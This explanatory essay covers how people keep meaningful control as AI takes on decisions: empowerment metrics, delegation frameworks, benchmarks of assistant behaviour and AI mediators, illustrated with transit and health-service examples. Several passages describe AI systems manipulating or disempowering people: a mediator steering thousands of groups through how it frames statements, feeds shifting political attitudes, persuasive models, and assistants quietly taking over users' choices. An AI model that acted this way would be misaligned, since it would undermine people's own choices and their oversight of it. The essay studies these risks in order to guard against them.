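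The payments company Klarna shows why a fallback matters. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and it began to recruit people again. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and reversing the latest step if it does worse than the people it replaced. An organisation should be able to expand, reduce or end an AI system's role. Klarna could recover because many people know how to do customer service, but few may know how to plan bus services if every city has stopped training planners.

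### One person and all of humanity

People can use some of these methods in their own lives. Chin and colleagues suggest that people write down their goals before relying heavily on AI and regularly review them without its help. If they notice that their goals have changed, they can ask whether they had a good reason to change them. Many users lack the self-awareness this takes, and it is a poor safeguard for children or people in a mental health crisis. Chin and colleagues therefore also propose public education, modelled on Australia's campaign about the dangers of the sun.

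Humanity's goals emerge from what billions of people argue about, buy and imitate, with occasional formal agreements such as the United Nations' development goals. No council can set those goals or cancel a contract on humanity's behalf. Chin and colleagues think the slowness of such agreements may be an advantage, because it gives people time to see whether a new goal is good for them. But a slow process protects people only if they finish it before AI settles the matter in practice.

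Having a variety of institutions is another protection at this scale, because they tend to fail for different reasons. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied an estimated 88% of the AI models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces. Chin and colleagues suggest giving AI companies heavier duties as more of society depends on them. Financial regulators already do this with the largest banks, which they sort into five groups. The top group has the strictest capital requirements, and regulators keep it empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

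### Meaningful human control

The best-known standard for control without constant supervision is "meaningful human control", which comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The idea won wide support, but governments and scholars still disagree about what it requires.

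*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in a situation, so that it would act differently if those facts or reasons were different.

They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The program did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A bus system could make a similar mistake by keeping the dialysis patients' stop open only because shoppers also use it. If the shops closed, the system could drop the stop even though the patients still needed it.

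Tracing means that at least one person who helps design or operate the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person needn't be present when the system acts. Airline pilots, for example, normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot may still be responsible for a crash if they should have checked beforehand whether the system would let them do the right thing. If the designers made such a check impossible, they may be responsible instead.

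Having a person present isn't enough to meet these conditions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that a person may be ineffective if the system works at a far greater speed and scale than they can follow.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The system can also track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of those of its operator. A planning system might therefore meet both conditions because it follows its supplier's reasons, while the council has little control over it. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant, and the theory doesn't resolve that disagreement.

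### Measuring how much people can change

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the action and S′ is the resulting state of the world. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the person could use to choose among their available actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about.

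| The council's position | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| It picks one of four plans, and each leads to a different network | 2 bits |
| It can approve or veto one plan, and the veto always works | 1 bit |
| It can approve or veto one plan, but the system ignores half of all vetoes | 0.32 bits |
| It picks one of four plans, but the system runs the same network whatever it picks | 0 bits |

Empowerment uses the maximum, so it measures what people could do rather than what they usually do. A council that vetoes one plan in a hundred still has 1 bit of empowerment as long as its veto works. The measure therefore suits the question of whether passengers could change their destination.

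Empowerment doesn't measure whether people want any of the outcomes. A choice among four terrible networks scores 2 bits, while a choice between two excellent ones scores 1. It counts all differences equally, so a choice among four paint colours for the buses scores higher than a vote on whether to have buses. It also doesn't detect manipulation. If the system persuades councillors to pick the third network every time, they still have 2 bits because they could have picked another. And people can have high empowerment without knowing which action leads to which result, like someone facing a row of unlabelled switches.

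A whole city has too many possible actions and outcomes for anyone to calculate this number. But the council could test its influence directly by asking for a real change once a year and recording how long the buses take to run differently.

### Training AI to leave choices to people

Researchers have begun to train AI on measures like this. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. A language model estimates how likely each stretch of human-written code is, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and each new piece of code has a 90% chance of being what the programmer would write, the assistant stops after six pieces, because the chance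 that seven pieces would all be right is 48%.

One AI programming assistant uses a method that doesn't require knowing the programmer's goal, which is useful when an assistant might guess wrong. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. In simulations where another AI played the programmer, it more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative on hard problems.

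But a predictable choice can still be important. If councillors always vote to protect the dialysis stop, an assistant trained this way might learn to fill in that vote for them. That would save them a little time but take away a decision they care about.

An assistant can also empower one person at another's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. However, the user achieved less. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give each person's influence, since the formula can't determine this.

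Researchers also use empowerment to measure how capable AI is. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies this measure to the agents themselves, so a high score shows only that the agent has influence over what happens.

### Testing how assistants treat their users

*HumanAgencyBench* tests six kinds of behaviour that might help people keep control of their own choices. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 possible user messages. The researchers narrowed these down to 500 varied messages and sent them to 25 models. Another OpenAI model, o3, then marked each answer out of ten, taking off points for specific faults.

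| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Helping the user learn without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Declining to become a partner or a substitute for a professional | 33.0% |
| Asking questions when a request lacks crucial information | 24.2% |

Scores varied widely among developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. The test measured this with cases such as a user who cares more about palindromes than money. Scores could fall from one generation to the next. Several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

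All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. What counts as a good score is also debatable. An experienced user may prefer that an assistant guess quickly rather than ask a question, and an adult may want an AI companion. The researchers discourage developers from treating the scores as targets. In a check with 468 people, o3's ratings agreed with the average human rating better than individual people's ratings did, but that average may be a poor guide to what supports agency.

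The test also uses single messages, while influence can build up over many conversations. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They found a severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand, such as when a user might let the AI make value judgments for them. But users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so training AI to please its users could make the problem worse.

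### Matching delegation to the task

Liu and Xu describe a way to divide decisions by risk. AI can decide alone on low-risk tasks, propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support people when the risk is high. They add that a human correction must take effect. If a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis, for example, the system has to accept the revised one.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind published in February 2026, also considers how easily people can undo or check a result. An agent might draft an email freely but need permission to send it. If people can't check the result of a task, the framework suggests dividing the task into parts small enough for them to check.

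Agents can also pass tasks on to other agents, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Suppose the council's assistant gives a job to a routing agent, which has a third agent count the passengers, and the count is wrong. Under the framework, each agent is responsible for its whole task, including the parts it passed on. The routing agent has to check the count and give the assistant a signed record of the check. It can share only the permissions that the counting agent needs. At certain points, called liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

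The framework is a proposal, and common systems for connecting agents still lack many of the features it needs. Its checks would cost money, so the designers suggest skipping most of them for short, minor tasks. They want people to get approval requests mainly when uncertainty or the stakes are high, because people who get too many stop reading them. They also warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs.

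Dividing a task into parts that people can check may hide a problem with the whole. If a plan closes 50 transit stops, each closure might pass its own test while nobody checks whether the network still serves the people who need it most.

### AI as a mediator

AI might also give groups more control by helping them work out what they want. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published trials of the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, mostly in small groups that discussed political questions. Each person privately wrote an opinion. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and used a voting rule to choose one. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

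Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Groups also tended to be less divided after the process. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the trials don't show that AI is better than a skilled mediator. Agreeing on a statement also doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and people may find it easier to agree on a vague statement.

Later projects have involved much larger groups. In early 2025, almost 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to help sort and summarise the ideas. Few people could have read them all, so without such help officials might have listened only to the most vocal residents.

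An AI mediator that writes the statements has a lot of influence over what people agree on. Suppose a group would accept either "fares should be lower for people who struggle to pay" or "people who can afford it should pay more". Both could lead to the same fares, but each would give a different side an advantage in the next debate. A mediator that always drafted the first kind of statement could influence thousands of groups without writing anything false.

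Other kinds of AI have already shifted opinions. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political attitudes to the right. The change persisted after the feed was switched off. In another experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in debates when it had basic facts about the person it was debating. An AI mediator would know much more, because each member of the group would have told it what they thought.

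Groups can limit this influence by using mediators from different suppliers, letting members submit their own statements, and publishing the original opinions so that others can check the summary. Human mediators can be biased too, and a city can't easily rerun a debate with a different person, but it could give the same opinions to a second AI in minutes and compare the results.

### Five decisions in a health service

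Suppose the board of a public health service is working out how far to delegate five decisions to AI. For each one, it considers what is at stake, how people could find a mistake and whether they could undo it.

| Decision | Stakes | Can people undo it? | Available check | How the board sorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing up nurses' rosters | Moderate | Yes, by changing the next roster | A computer can check staffing levels, hours and qualifications | Delegate |
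| Reading breast cancer scans | High | Partly, but a delay may cost a life | Biopsies, later diagnoses and test scans | Delegate with audit |
| Ordering the waiting list for hip replacements | Moderate to high | Partly, by moving patients up the list | Waiting times, patients' results and appeals | Delegate with audit |
| Closing a maternity unit | High | Hardly, once its staff have left | Predictions of travel times and safety, but no test of fairness | Reserve |
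| Withdrawing life support when a patient's wishes are unknown | Very high | No | No agreed test | Reserve |

The rosters are the easiest of the five to delegate, even though they may be the hardest to calculate. The board sets limits on night shifts and lets nurses object to a roster before it takes effect.

An audit of the scans has to be well designed. Suppose an AI reads 100,000 scans a year and 500 of them show cancer. If doctors reread a random 2%, they will see only about ten cancers. An AI that misses 10% of cancers would miss about one of those, and an AI that misses 20% would miss about two, so the doctors couldn't tell which one they had. If they instead slip in 500 old scans with confirmed cancers, the first AI would miss about 50 and the second about 100. They should also track cancers that appear between screenings, since the AI might do worse on new cases than on old ones.

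The board decides how much weight to give pain, time already waited and ability to work when ordering the waiting list. AI applies these priorities, and staff check each month whether patients from some districts wait longer for no good reason. The AI's mandate expires after a year, and the service keeps enough trained staff to order the list by hand.

AI can still help with the reserved decisions. It can estimate how much further women would have to travel if the maternity unit closed, and how many staff the unit would need to stay open. But the board should also ask midwives and local residents for options. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, takes its title from the complaint that AI "only shows me one road". In a decision about life support, AI could summarise the patient's condition and past statements, while doctors and the family discuss what the patient would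 have wanted.

Someone who cares only about results might object to reserving the maternity unit decision for the board if the AI's plan would save more lives. The board could reply that it is free to adopt the AI's plan, and that residents can remove its members if they ignore good evidence. That reply is weaker if the board often ignores such evidence, so the board should publish the AI's advice along with its own reasons.

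The board can sort a decision differently as the evidence changes. If the scan audit finds very few errors for several years, doctors might reread fewer scans. If staff can no longer order the waiting list by hand, the board might give part of that work back to them. AI could suggest such changes, but the board should do the sorting itself, because whoever controls it can decide how much AI is allowed to do.
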